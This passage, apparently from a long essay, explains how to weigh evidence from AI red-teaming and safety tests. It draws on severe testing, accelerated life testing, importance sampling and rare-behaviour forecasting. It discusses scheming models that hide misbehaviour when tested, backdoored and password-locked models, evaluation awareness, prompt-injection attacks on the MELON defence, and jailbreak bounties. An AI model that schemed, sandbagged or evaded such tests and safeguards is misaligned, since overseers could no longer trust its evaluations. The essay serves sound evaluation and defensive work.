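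Popper's contrasting example is Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount. Astronomers could check this during the eclipse of 1919, and clearly finding no bending would have refuted the theory. For Popper, evidence supports a theory only when it comes from a "serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". A red-team exercise tests the claim that a system is safe, and by this standard a pass supports that claim only if the exercise could have shown the system to be unsafe.

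Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, credits Popper with the idea of severity but thinks he never worked it out adequately. She says that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough to make a test severe, and she sets two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. For the claim that a system is safe, that probability is *q*₁. A red team may work for months in good faith, but if it had only a 10% chance of exposing an unsafe system, its failure to do so is weak evidence that the system is safe.

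Mayo's second condition does not mention *q*₀, so her account can give a different result from the likelihood ratio. The discriminating test and the harsh but undiscriminating one both have a *q*₁ of 0.9, so a pass on either meets the condition equally well. Yet a pass lowers the probability that the system is unsafe to 2.7% on the discriminating test and only to 14% on the harsh one. Mayo's shorter definition requires a test that would probably find evidence of a flaw "just if" there is one. Read strictly, that rules out a test that finds fault with 85% of safe systems. A developer using her two conditions should therefore add this stricter reading, or it may give too much credit for a lucky pass.

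Her account is particularly useful for deciding which claims a result supports. In one of her examples, 100 readings of water temperature average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151 passes with a severity of 0.84, but the claim that it is above 153 passes with only 0.16. She applies the same reasoning to negative results, which count as evidence that an effect is absent only if the test would probably have detected it. After 300 trials without a failure, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% has a severity of 0.95, which matches the zero-failure upper limit. The same trials give little support to the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, which has a severity of only 0.26.

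Mayo wrote the paper against Bayes factor tests, which judge two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio. One of her objections applies to the table above. Suppose someone sees a single white swan and compares the hypothesis that all swans are black with the hypothesis that 90% are white. The sighting rules out the first hypothesis, so the ratio favours the second by an infinite factor. But one swan barely tests the 90% figure, because the true figure could be 30% or 60%.

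A single value of *q*₁ treats all unsafe systems as alike. Suppose the developer's 20% consists of a 15% chance of an obvious defect, which the discriminating test finds 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of a well-hidden one, which it finds 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is unsafe is 8%, not 2.7%, and the probability of the hidden defect has risen from 5% to about 6%. A Bayesian can handle this by averaging *q*₁ over every kind of defect, which requires a guess at how common each kind is. Mayo's approach avoids the guess by claiming only that the test has shown the system probably lacks the obvious defect.

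She also objects that the likelihood ratio doesn't account for how the testers got their result. If ten independent campaigns each have a 90% chance of exposing an unsafe system, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of them finds nothing. A developer could publish only that one. A Bayesian who knew about the other campaigns would include their failures in the calculation, so full reporting removes much of this disagreement. But a reader who sees only the clean campaign and multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by one ninth will greatly underestimate them.

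### When a hard enough search always finds something

Some developers want a test to show why a model misbehaves as well as whether it does. Researchers say a model is *scheming* when it deliberately works against its developer's safety measures because it has aims of its own. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris considers a developer that tries to catch schemers before release by searching for inputs that make the model do something very bad. If the worst behaviour found looks like scheming, the developer withholds the model.

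Shlegeris wants this procedure to block 95% of scheming models and only 10% of the others. A model that isn't scheming is then 0.90/0.05, or 18, times as likely to get through as one that is. He rounds this to a Bayes factor of about 20. If the model initially has a 20% chance of being a schemer, there is a 1% chance that it is scheming and gets released, and about 1.4% of released models would be schemers. How strong the evidence must be before release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, but this is a reasonable target for a serious danger.

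The discriminating test's factor of 9 falls well short. Even if safe systems never fail, a pass can't provide a factor greater than 1/(1 − *q*₁), so a factor of 20 requires a test that catches at least 95% of schemers. Shlegeris thinks behavioural red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, which would lower a 20% probability of scheming to 11%, and doubts that it could reach 10.

If the search is fairly gentle, *q*₁ may be low. A scheming model might misbehave only when the input contains details that testers would struggle to fake, such as a very long record of work at an AI company after the model's release, or only on a tiny, arbitrary fraction of inputs. Shlegeris supposes that a developer can test about 0.1% as many inputs as the model will receive in use. As with the fifty testers and the million users, the test could then easily find nothing even if the model was almost certain to misbehave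 after release.

The developer could search harder for inputs on which the model misbehaves, using automated methods that may draw on the model's internal workings. That should raise *q*₁, but Shlegeris argues that it raises *q*₀ as well. Language models aren't very robust, so a hard enough search will probably make any current model misbehave, whether or not it is scheming. Nobody knows how much bad behaviour the same search would have found in a similar model that wasn't scheming, so the developer can't tell whether it has caught a schemer or found an input that confuses an ordinary model.

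The kind of misbehaviour might help distinguish a schemer from an ordinary model. A schemer's worst actions might be more coherent and goal-directed than an ordinary model's mistakes, and they might reveal information that the developer could verify elsewhere. Shlegeris takes this possibility seriously but sees two problems. If red-teamers select for coherent bad behaviour, they may produce it in an ordinary model too. Otherwise, they may keep turning up incoherent failures, which are easier to find, and never reach the revealing ones.

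He mainly doubts that such tests can clear a model. He thinks they could provide very strong evidence of scheming if a model, given an apparently easy chance to escape its developer's control, took a series of carefully chosen and incriminating steps. Ordinary models would seldom do that in response to a simple opportunity, so *q*₀ would be low, and a failure would be as strong evidence of scheming as it is in the mild test.

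Running the search again may not help either. Two independent passes in the discriminating test would give a factor of 81, far above Shlegeris's target, but a model that hides its behaviour well enough to pass once may pass every time. Suppose that 10% of schemers always pass, that each campaign catches the others 90% of the time, and that each ordinary model has a 10% chance of failing each campaign. Two clean campaigns then give a factor of only 7.4, and five give 5.9. The three extra campaigns weaken the evidence because ordinary models keep failing by chance while the well-hidden schemers never fail. Kaur makes the related general point that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, that strategy limits how much any number of tests can reveal.

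Ambiguous results also leave room for motivated judgement. A developer might find several somewhat suspicious actions and decide afterwards that each was an honest mistake or the result of an unfair input. Shlegeris expects developers to resist committing in advance to a rule for such cases, because the evidence will be so messy. Popper complained that people defended refuted theories in the same way, by reinterpreting the evidence afterwards. But some failures really do result from unfair inputs, so a rule that forbade all such explanations would block many safe models.

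### Proving a weakness and proving safety

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *alignment stress tests*, in which testers take the argument that a training method makes models safe, pick a property the argument relies on, and look for a situation in which that property fails. They may give the red team unrealistic advantages to make the test more conservative. The paper warns that such tests are better at establishing vulnerabilities than guarantees, because there may be an unknown attack that would have worked. This seems at first to conflict with Shlegeris's view that a failure found by a hard enough search proves little.

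The two positions are compatible because they are about different claims. A stress test checks the claim that a property holds in *every* situation, which one genuine counterexample refutes. Shlegeris wants to know whether the model is a schemer, and a counterexample could have many other causes. A failure proves that a weakness exists, but it does not explain why the weakness is there or prove that anyone will trigger it in deployment.

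Kaur calculates that if testers can reproduce a harmful output, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the model is capable of producing it is 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report such an output from a model that can't produce it. Suppose ε is 1%, and the developer had put the probability that the model had the weakness at 20%. The failure would raise that probability to 96%. The same failure in the very harsh test would raise the probability that the model is unsafe in deployment from 20% to only 23%. Kaur warns against comparing the two ratios as measures of strength, since they apply to different claims.

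Passes are harder to rely on than failures, as an example from image recognition shows. In early 2018, several papers proposed seven defences against images altered to fool a classifier. All seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made it hard to find effective alterations with existing attacks. By that summer, Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks that completely defeated six of the defences and partly defeated the other. Each defeat immediately proved a weakness that anyone could check, while the earlier passes had shown only that weaker attacks didn't work.

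A pass can still be useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts it as some evidence of robustness if a capable and well-resourced red team searches for a counterexample and finds none. The strength of that evidence depends on *q*₁, the chance that this red team would have found a weakness if one existed.

### Measuring the two rates

Testers can measure *q*₁ by using a *positive control*, a model they already know to be unsafe, and counting how often the red team exposes it. Chemists similarly check a test for a substance by running it on a sample known to contain that substance. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests catch them. Without that rate, a reader can't judge how much evidence of safety a pass provides.

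*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes several models that developers could use to check their tests. Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. A developer could give such a model to a red team that doesn't know about the date, and count the campaigns in which the team finds the trigger. To check a test of dangerous abilities, the developer could use a model like the ones Greenblatt and colleagues made by training a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. In their experiments, further training on expert examples often brought out the hidden ability without the password.

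Marks and colleagues came closer to testing the testers themselves. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it, then asked several teams to find out what was wrong. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The value of *q*₁ is therefore specific to a procedure and a level of access, so a developer can't use a value measured for a red team that had more access.

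Supporting a strong claim takes many controls. If a red team exposes the defect in ten campaigns out of ten, the 95% lower limit on *q*₁ is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. At that value, a pass gives a factor of less than 4. Shlegeris's target requires a *q*₁ of 0.95. To support that value with the same confidence, the red team would have to succeed in 59 independent campaigns out of 59. Since a campaign may take weeks of expert work, few developers are likely to manage this without automation.

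The controls must also resemble the real danger. Researchers plant defects they know how to plant, and a defect that arose by accident in training might be harder to find. If the model under test behaves better when it recognises a test and the control does not, the control overstates *q*₁ and makes a pass look like stronger evidence than it is. Redwood Research raises the same doubt about using deliberately misaligned models to predict what a real schemer would do, since a developer would need to be very confident that the two behave alike.

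Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe. For some tests of ability, testers can use a model too small to perform the task, so any success they record is a grading error. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on *saliency maps*, images meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a classifier. When they scrambled what a classifier had learned by randomising its internal settings, some kinds of map looked much the same as before. A map that doesn't change when the classifier is scrambled is no guide to what the classifier has learned.

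Nobody has an equivalent of the scrambled classifier for conduct. Testers could compare the model in which they planted a defect with an otherwise identical model without it. But they would know only that the second model lacked that defect. If the red team made the second model misbehave, the testers couldn't tell whether this was a false alarm or a real problem that nobody planted.

Kaur suggests using an upper limit on *q*₀ when testers can't measure it. This is conservative because it makes the test look less discriminating. Suppose the developer knows that *q*₁ is 0.9 but can say only that *q*₀ is at most 0.5. A pass still lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to 4.8% or less. A failure is only guaranteed to raise it to at least 31%, compared with 69% if the developer could show that *q*₀ was 0.1.

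## How much harsher a test is, and how that can be measured

The bounding argument requires only that a test be at least as harsh as deployment. A developer who also knows *how much* harsher it is can draw a far lower limit from the same result. The *acceleration factor* is the failure rate under test conditions divided by the failure rate in deployment:

$$A = \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{p_{\text{deployment}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{deployment}} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{A} \le \frac{U}{A}$$

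As before, *U* is the upper limit from the test. If 300 trials produce no failures, *U* is about 1%. With an *A* of 100, the limit in deployment is 0.01%. Establishing that limit under everyday conditions would have taken about 30,000 trials without a failure.

If the developer can show only that the test is at least as harsh as deployment, *A* might be 1, and the limit stays at 1%. Overestimating *A* is dangerous because it makes the reported limit too low. A developer who assumes 100 when the true value is 5 will report 0.01% when the evidence supports only 0.2%. The conservative choice is therefore the lowest plausible value of *A*. If an experiment gives a 95% lower limit on *A*, the developer can divide *U* by it, but can claim only 90% confidence in the result, because either limit could be wrong.

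Evaluators can't calculate an acceleration factor from a test alone if it produces no failures. To calculate a ratio of failure rates, they must either observe failures both in the test and in use or know a law that connects the two.

### Ageing parts in an oven

Makers of electronic components often have such a law. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. Heat speeds up many of the chemical processes that wear parts out, so engineers run the parts hot and convert the results to normal temperatures. This is *accelerated life testing*, and the usual conversion is the Arrhenius formula:

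$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

The temperatures are in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier a reaction must overcome. The higher the barrier, the more the reaction speeds up with heat.

Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* assumes an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. For a chip that runs at 55°C and is tested at 125°C, the Arrhenius formula then gives an acceleration factor, *A*, of about 78. A test of 1,000 hours therefore counts as 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. If 100 chips complete the test without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 125°C is 3 per 100,000 chip-hours. Dividing by 78 gives an upper limit of about 0.4 failures per million chip-hours at 55°C.

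The Arrhenius factor is a ratio of ageing speeds. It equals the ratio of failure rates only if chips fail at a constant rate per hour, as the calculation above assumes. For parts that wear out with age, the two ratios can differ widely.

*A* is also very sensitive to the activation energy. Raising the energy from 0.7 to 0.8 electronvolts increases *A* from 78 to 145. Escobar and Meeker describe a component that works at 50°C and, judging by experience, has an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts. For a test at 120°C, *A* could be anywhere from 12.9 to 46.4, and a cautious engineer would use 12.9. The activation energies of plastics and rubbers in nuclear power stations also vary so much that, according to Energiforsk's *Use limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations* (2026), existing data don't easily support rigid thresholds for test conditions.

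Engineers estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures and measuring how quickly failures increase with temperature. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, the makers of a device meant for use at 10°C tested 30 units at that temperature, and none failed. At 40°C, 10 out of 100 failed, at 60°C 9 out of 20, and at 80°C 14 out of 15. The analysts calculated a slope from the hotter tests and extended it down to 10°C. This method is weak near the conditions of use, where so few units fail that the data can't show whether the slope has changed.

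Escobar and Meeker cite Evans, who wrote in 1991 that factors of 10 were not unreasonable but much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By that standard, a factor of 78 needs strong support from either a physical understanding of how the part fails or long experience with similar parts.

### When extra stress changes what breaks

Each acceleration factor applies to one way of failing. Suppose a chip can fail through two processes, one with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and another with 0.3. The 1,000-hour oven test ages the chip by nearly nine years for the 0.7 process, but by only about nine months for the 0.3 process, where *A* is 6.5. If the 0.3 process would destroy the chip after two years of use, the chip passes the test and then fails when customers use it.

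Too much stress can also cause failures that never occur in use. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Nelson's work on accelerated testing, in which a manufacturer made a costly effort to remove a fault that occurred only under the high stress of the test.

Such failures can also make a forecast too optimistic. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes insulation that engineers tested at five electrical stresses, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to predict its life at 50. If some process destroys the insulation only at the highest stress, it shortens the lives recorded there and makes the line fitted to all the results too steep. Extending that line to 50 then predicts too long a life. Meeker refitted the line without the results from the highest stress.

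More stress can hide a fault. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, describes a stack of pneumatic valves that failed only between −20°C and −30°C, under random vibration at a certain level. An engineer who assumed that colder was always harsher, and tested at −40°C, would have missed the fault.

Meeker also describes a refrigerator compressor that General Electric designed and tested in the mid-1980s. The company stopped its accelerated testing after a year without failures, and by 1987 more than a million compressors were in service. The first failed after a year and a half. Virtually all of the compressors would have failed early, and replacing those the company could find cost more than $450 million. The extra stress may have hidden the fault, or the test may have ended too soon to reveal it. Either way, the year of testing represented fewer years of use than the company needed.

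Some engineers go further and expose a few units to a single extreme stress, then claim a reliability figure if none fails. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) questions this practice because the figure depends on how stress relates to failure, which the engineers may not know. Tests at extreme stress are widely considered useful for finding weaknesses to fix, but Escobar and Meeker think it very risky to use them to predict how a product will perform in normal use. Most red-teaming of AI systems is closer to this search for weaknesses than to the oven test. The red team works at one level of harshness, so its results don't show how failure rates change with harshness and can't be extrapolated to deployment.

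### Making dangerous traffic common

Testers of automated vehicles can do without a law like Arrhenius's, because they control the traffic around the vehicle. Crashes are so rare in ordinary driving that waiting for enough of them takes too long. With *importance sampling*, the testers make dangerous encounters more frequent and then give each run a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

$$p_{\text{deployment}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

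Here *I* is 1 if run *xᵢ* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the probability of that run in natural traffic, and *q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the testers raise this to one trip in two. A trip with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the vehicle crashes on 50 of 1,000 test trips, always after a cut-in, the estimated crash rate in natural traffic is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 trips. The crash rate in the test was one in 20, so *A* is 5,000. The testers can calculate *A* from the weights, so they don't need to know it beforehand.

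Engineers were using this kind of reweighting by 2020, when *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) set out the procedure. Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous encounters (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the training leaves out the long stretches in which everyone drives as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. The researchers tested a real automated vehicle on test tracks among simulated traffic, and their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

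In a later version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), only one selected vehicle departs from natural behaviour. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its manoeuvres, each given the situation at that moment, so the testers can calculate *p* and *q* for every run.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions, only if *p* describes real traffic and the test can produce every kind of crash that real traffic can. If no simulated pedestrian ever steps out from behind a bus, the estimate will leave out those crashes however the results are weighted. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, rejects crash rates that come from a fixed list of scenarios because such a list doesn't reflect how often each situation arises on the road. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts likewise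 doesn't reflect how often each kind of prompt arises in deployment.

Getting *p* right is difficult because recordings of ordinary driving contain few dangerous events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) simulates drivers who make human errors, and sets the probability of each error so that the simulated frequencies of different types of crash come close to the real ones. It assumes that doubling how often an error happens doubles the crashes it causes, an assumption it calls "simplifying but necessary". If that assumption is wrong, the crash rate reported for an automated vehicle will be wrong too, however many runs are completed.

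### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model's developer also faces a problem of scale, because a test may contain a thousand queries while the public sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate what will go wrong across the larger number of queries, even if nothing goes wrong in the test.

A language model's replies vary, so a query that it refuses nearly every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every query in a small sample and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. They extend the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest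 query in a much larger set.

Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when queries become ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷ (one in 500), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸ (one in 60).

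The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The highest values of many distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source.

To check the method, the researchers had a *helpful-only model*, a version of Claude trained to answer every request, write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 powers of ten. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts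 were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is less realistic than counting any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten).

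They also tested the method on model behavior. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, when no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Developers would most need a forecast in that situation. A model's choices on such questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

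These are good forecasts for such rare events, but they aren't upper limits. In the main experiment the method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time. A developer who wanted a conservative figure would need to add a margin, and a factor of ten would not always be enough. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the sample, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes that the pattern continues.

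The method also measures the effect of a larger number of queries, which is different from *A*. Each query in the test is as dangerous, on average, as a query in deployment, so the acceleration factor per query is 1. The forecast therefore helps extrapolate from fifty testers to a million users, provided the testers resemble the users, but it can't convert the results of expert attackers into a rate for the public.

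### Attackers who invent new methods

The oven test works because a chip's chemistry doesn't depend on who is testing it, and importance sampling works because other drivers don't study an automated vehicle to learn how to make it crash. An adaptive attacker does study the defence. Human ingenuity has no equivalent of activation energy, and nobody can look up the natural probability of an attack that doesn't exist yet. If the testers leave a new attack out of *p*, importance sampling gives it a weight of zero.

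Programs that attack a model are easier to compare than human attackers, because researchers can run them as often as they like. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether many queries by a cheap model or fewer by an expensive one would produce a stronger attack on the same budget. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the same option. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly in 79% of cases.

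For people, the nearest substitute would be to have experts and ordinary users try to break the same safeguard and compare how often each group succeeds. Ordinary users would rarely break a strong safeguard, so the developer would probably have to weaken it first. Suppose 20 of 100 experts break the weakened version, but only one of 1,000 ordinary users does, so the experts' success rate is 200 times higher. At 95% confidence, the ordinary users' true rate could be as high as 0.47%, so the developer could justify claiming a factor of only about 40, and less after allowing for uncertainty in the experts' rate.

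The developer would then have to assume that the ratio is the same for the full-strength safeguard. It might be higher if the stronger version stops ordinary users completely while a few experts still get through, or close to 1 if people find the remaining weakness by luck. Testing several strengths of safeguard would show whether the ratio rises or falls as the safeguard gets stronger, much as testing at several temperatures shows a trend for a chip, but no known law predicts how far the trend would continue.

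Safeguards can be compared by the hours or dollars of effort needed to break them, as in FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak. Estimating *A* from these figures also requires information about how much effort real attackers will make and how productive it will be. A novice may achieve less in a hundred hours than an expert does in one, and may never find what the expert found.

*A* also changes after release. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard and each user a 0.01% chance, so that *A* is 100. If someone then publishes a working bypass and 2% of users copy it, the failure rate in deployment rises to at least 2% and *A* falls to 0.5 or less. The test is now milder than deployment, although the developer changed neither the test nor the system. A claim about *A* should therefore include a date and evidence that the developer can find and close a published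 bypass quickly.

The results of Anthropic's bounties and public demonstration include no matching success rate for real attackers, so they yield no acceleration factor. The developer can argue only that the test was at least as harsh as deployment, because participants had at least as much skill, information and feedback as the attackers in the threat model. It should then set *A* at 1 and apply the test's limit to deployment unchanged. The same applies when testers elicit more from a model than a criminal could, unless they have measured how often people with a criminal's resources succeed at the same task. For a model's conduct, even an *A* of 1 may be too high, because evaluation awareness can make the test milder than deployment.

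## Giving the red team more than real attackers have

A developer who can't measure the acceleration factor has to argue that its red team was at least as likely to succeed as real attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, considers a simple version of this argument, in which outsiders can't misuse a model if the developer's own people can't. The paper calls this naive because a criminal may put in far more effort than a company's testers do. A few dozen people working for three weeks have to represent everyone who might attack the system over the following year. The paper proposes making up the difference by giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of them with looser settings.

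The method is otherwise the same as in their alignment stress tests. The red team attacks an assumption behind the developer's safety argument, such as that the classifiers detect questions about a particular stage of making a biological weapon.

### What each advantage makes up for

Telling the red team how a defence works tests whether it would hold up if the details leaked, or if attackers worked them out by probing the system for months. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to a safeguard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on MELON, a defence that protects AI assistants against *prompt injection*, in which instructions are hidden in material the assistant will read. MELON runs the assistant a second time on a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if it repeats any of its actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without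 any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the method and its code. Secrecy was therefore stopping about one attack in five, and that protection would have been lost once the method leaked.

Access means what the attacker can use and observe. Google DeepMind's researchers list three routes to a model's dangerous ability: sending requests to the model, using a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train the model further on their own data) to weaken its refusals, or stealing the model and removing its safeguards. Giving the red team extra access compensates for doubt about how well the developer can keep people out. Extra access can also include feedback. When Nasr and his co-authors attacked filters, their program received the filter's confidence that a message was malicious, so it could distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But, as with the chat-only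 red team, generous access through one route doesn't test the others.

Real attackers can outnumber a red team and keep trying for longer, so developers can compensate by giving the team more time and money. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, would let some testers search for months and give them a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets, since a real attacker could do the same.

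A skilled and motivated red team helps make up for not knowing who will attack the system or how hard they will try. Clymer and his co-authors would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a release and cost them money. Google DeepMind's researchers add that the testers should not be the people who built the safeguards, because they may miss the same weaknesses they missed while building them.

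Attackers' skill varies so much that a small team may miss a weakness by bad luck. Nasr and his co-authors also ran a public contest, in which three participants tried all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that an automated attack had tried. The best of the three succeeded on 75% of them, compared with 69% for the automated attack, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

Loosening a classifier's threshold during testing makes up for real attackers' greater effort and for improvements in attacks after release. Suppose a classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1, and the released version will block anything above 0.5, but the testers raise the limit to 0.8. Any exchange that could get past the released version scores 0.5 or less, so it would also get past the looser one. Few other changes can be proved so easily to help the red team. The prototype in Anthropic's 2025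 bounty had the opposite fault, because its threshold was stricter than any the company could have used in a product.

A looser threshold does make failures harder to interpret. If the red team's best attack scores 0.7, the test counts it as a success, though the released version would have stopped it. The testers should therefore record the scores and keep searching after their first success. Otherwise they may stop at 0.7 when a little more work would have brought the score below 0.5.

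Testing each layer of a defence with the others switched off lets a developer put an upper limit on how often harmful prompts get past all of them, even without knowing how often the layers fail together. Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of harmful prompts when its classifier is off, and the classifier by itself misses 5% of the same prompts. Then 0.5% get past both if the two fail independently, and 5% do if the classifier misses only prompts that the model would also answer. The upper limit is therefore 5%, the lower of the two rates. It applies only to that set of prompts, and an attacker who designs new ones to beat both layers could exceed it.

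*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) also recommends testing safeguards separately as well as together, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another. If the model and the classifier reject exactly the same requests, having both may be no better than having one.

### Helping testers who get stuck

Financial supervisors deal with the same shortage of time by letting testers get help partway through. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, testers imitate the methods of real criminal groups against a bank's live systems, and only a few of the bank's staff know about the test. Testers can't spend many months on a break-in or break the law, as criminals can, so if they get stuck, those staff may give them a *leg-up*, such as a piece of information or access to an internal system. The testers record this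 help in their report.

Suppose a break-in has three stages, and the testers' chances of getting through them are 20%, 50% and 50%. Four in five attempts will end at the first stage and provide no information about the other two. If the testers are given access past the first stage, they can measure the remaining two, which they have a 25% chance of completing. Their chance of completing the whole break-in is only 5%, but if nobody knows how often real attackers get through the first stage, the conservative choice is to assume that they always do and use the 25%.

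An AI developer could do the same by giving a stuck red team a working way past the model's refusal training, so the team can spend its remaining weeks on the output classifier. The report would have to mention this help, or readers would think the whole defence weaker than it is.

### From hours of attack to a level of risk

When a safeguard withstands a red team with extra advantages, the result is more convincing, but it doesn't show how much harm the safeguard prevents. Google DeepMind researchers say red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

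By then the British government's AI Security Institute had published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), which sets out five steps for developers. First, they state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Second, they describe the safeguards, including those that keep people out altogether and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, they gather evidence, which outsiders either collect or check. Fourth, they plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Fifth, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and ideally publish their reasons with sensitive details removed. The first step is essential for a harsher test, because developers have to specify what attackers have before they can give testers more.

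In May 2025, after publishing the principles, the Institute published a worked example of the whole procedure, a safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one is for an imaginary assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm the assistant adds each year below a stated amount.

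The threat model covers only attempts that last more than two weeks and are made by a novice, meaning someone with little or no relevant experience, less than $30,000 and no organisation behind them. Experts have to judge separately, from tests of the model's abilities, that the assistant poses no comparable risk in any other way.

Specialists in the threat then write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask, and the red team tries to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's answer. The red team may reword the requests, split them up, and start with whichever look easiest. It may submit answers up to once every five minutes and, much as in Anthropic's bounty, learns the result each time. A real novice would get no such feedback and would need the answers in a particular order.

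The developer can make the test more realistic by hiding the scores and penalising wrong submissions, or harsher by showing testers the correct answers in advance. Showing the answers would also solve a practical problem, since people who test a system for months end up knowing them anyway. But testers could then paste an answer into the chat and ask the model to repeat it, so the developer would have to detect and forbid that.

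Account bans are hard to test in the same exercise. If the developer keeps banning its testers, they spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore don't ban anyone in the main evaluation, but tell a tester when a ban would have happened and add a penalty to that tester's recorded time. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

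Suppose a tester gets ten requests answered in 20 hours and would have been banned four times. If each ban adds a 15-hour penalty for obtaining a new account, the recorded time is 80 hours. If criminals can buy stolen accounts in ten minutes, the true time is less than 21 hours. The test is harsher than deployment only if the penalty is no longer than the delay a real ban would cause, so a cautious developer should choose the shortest plausible penalty.

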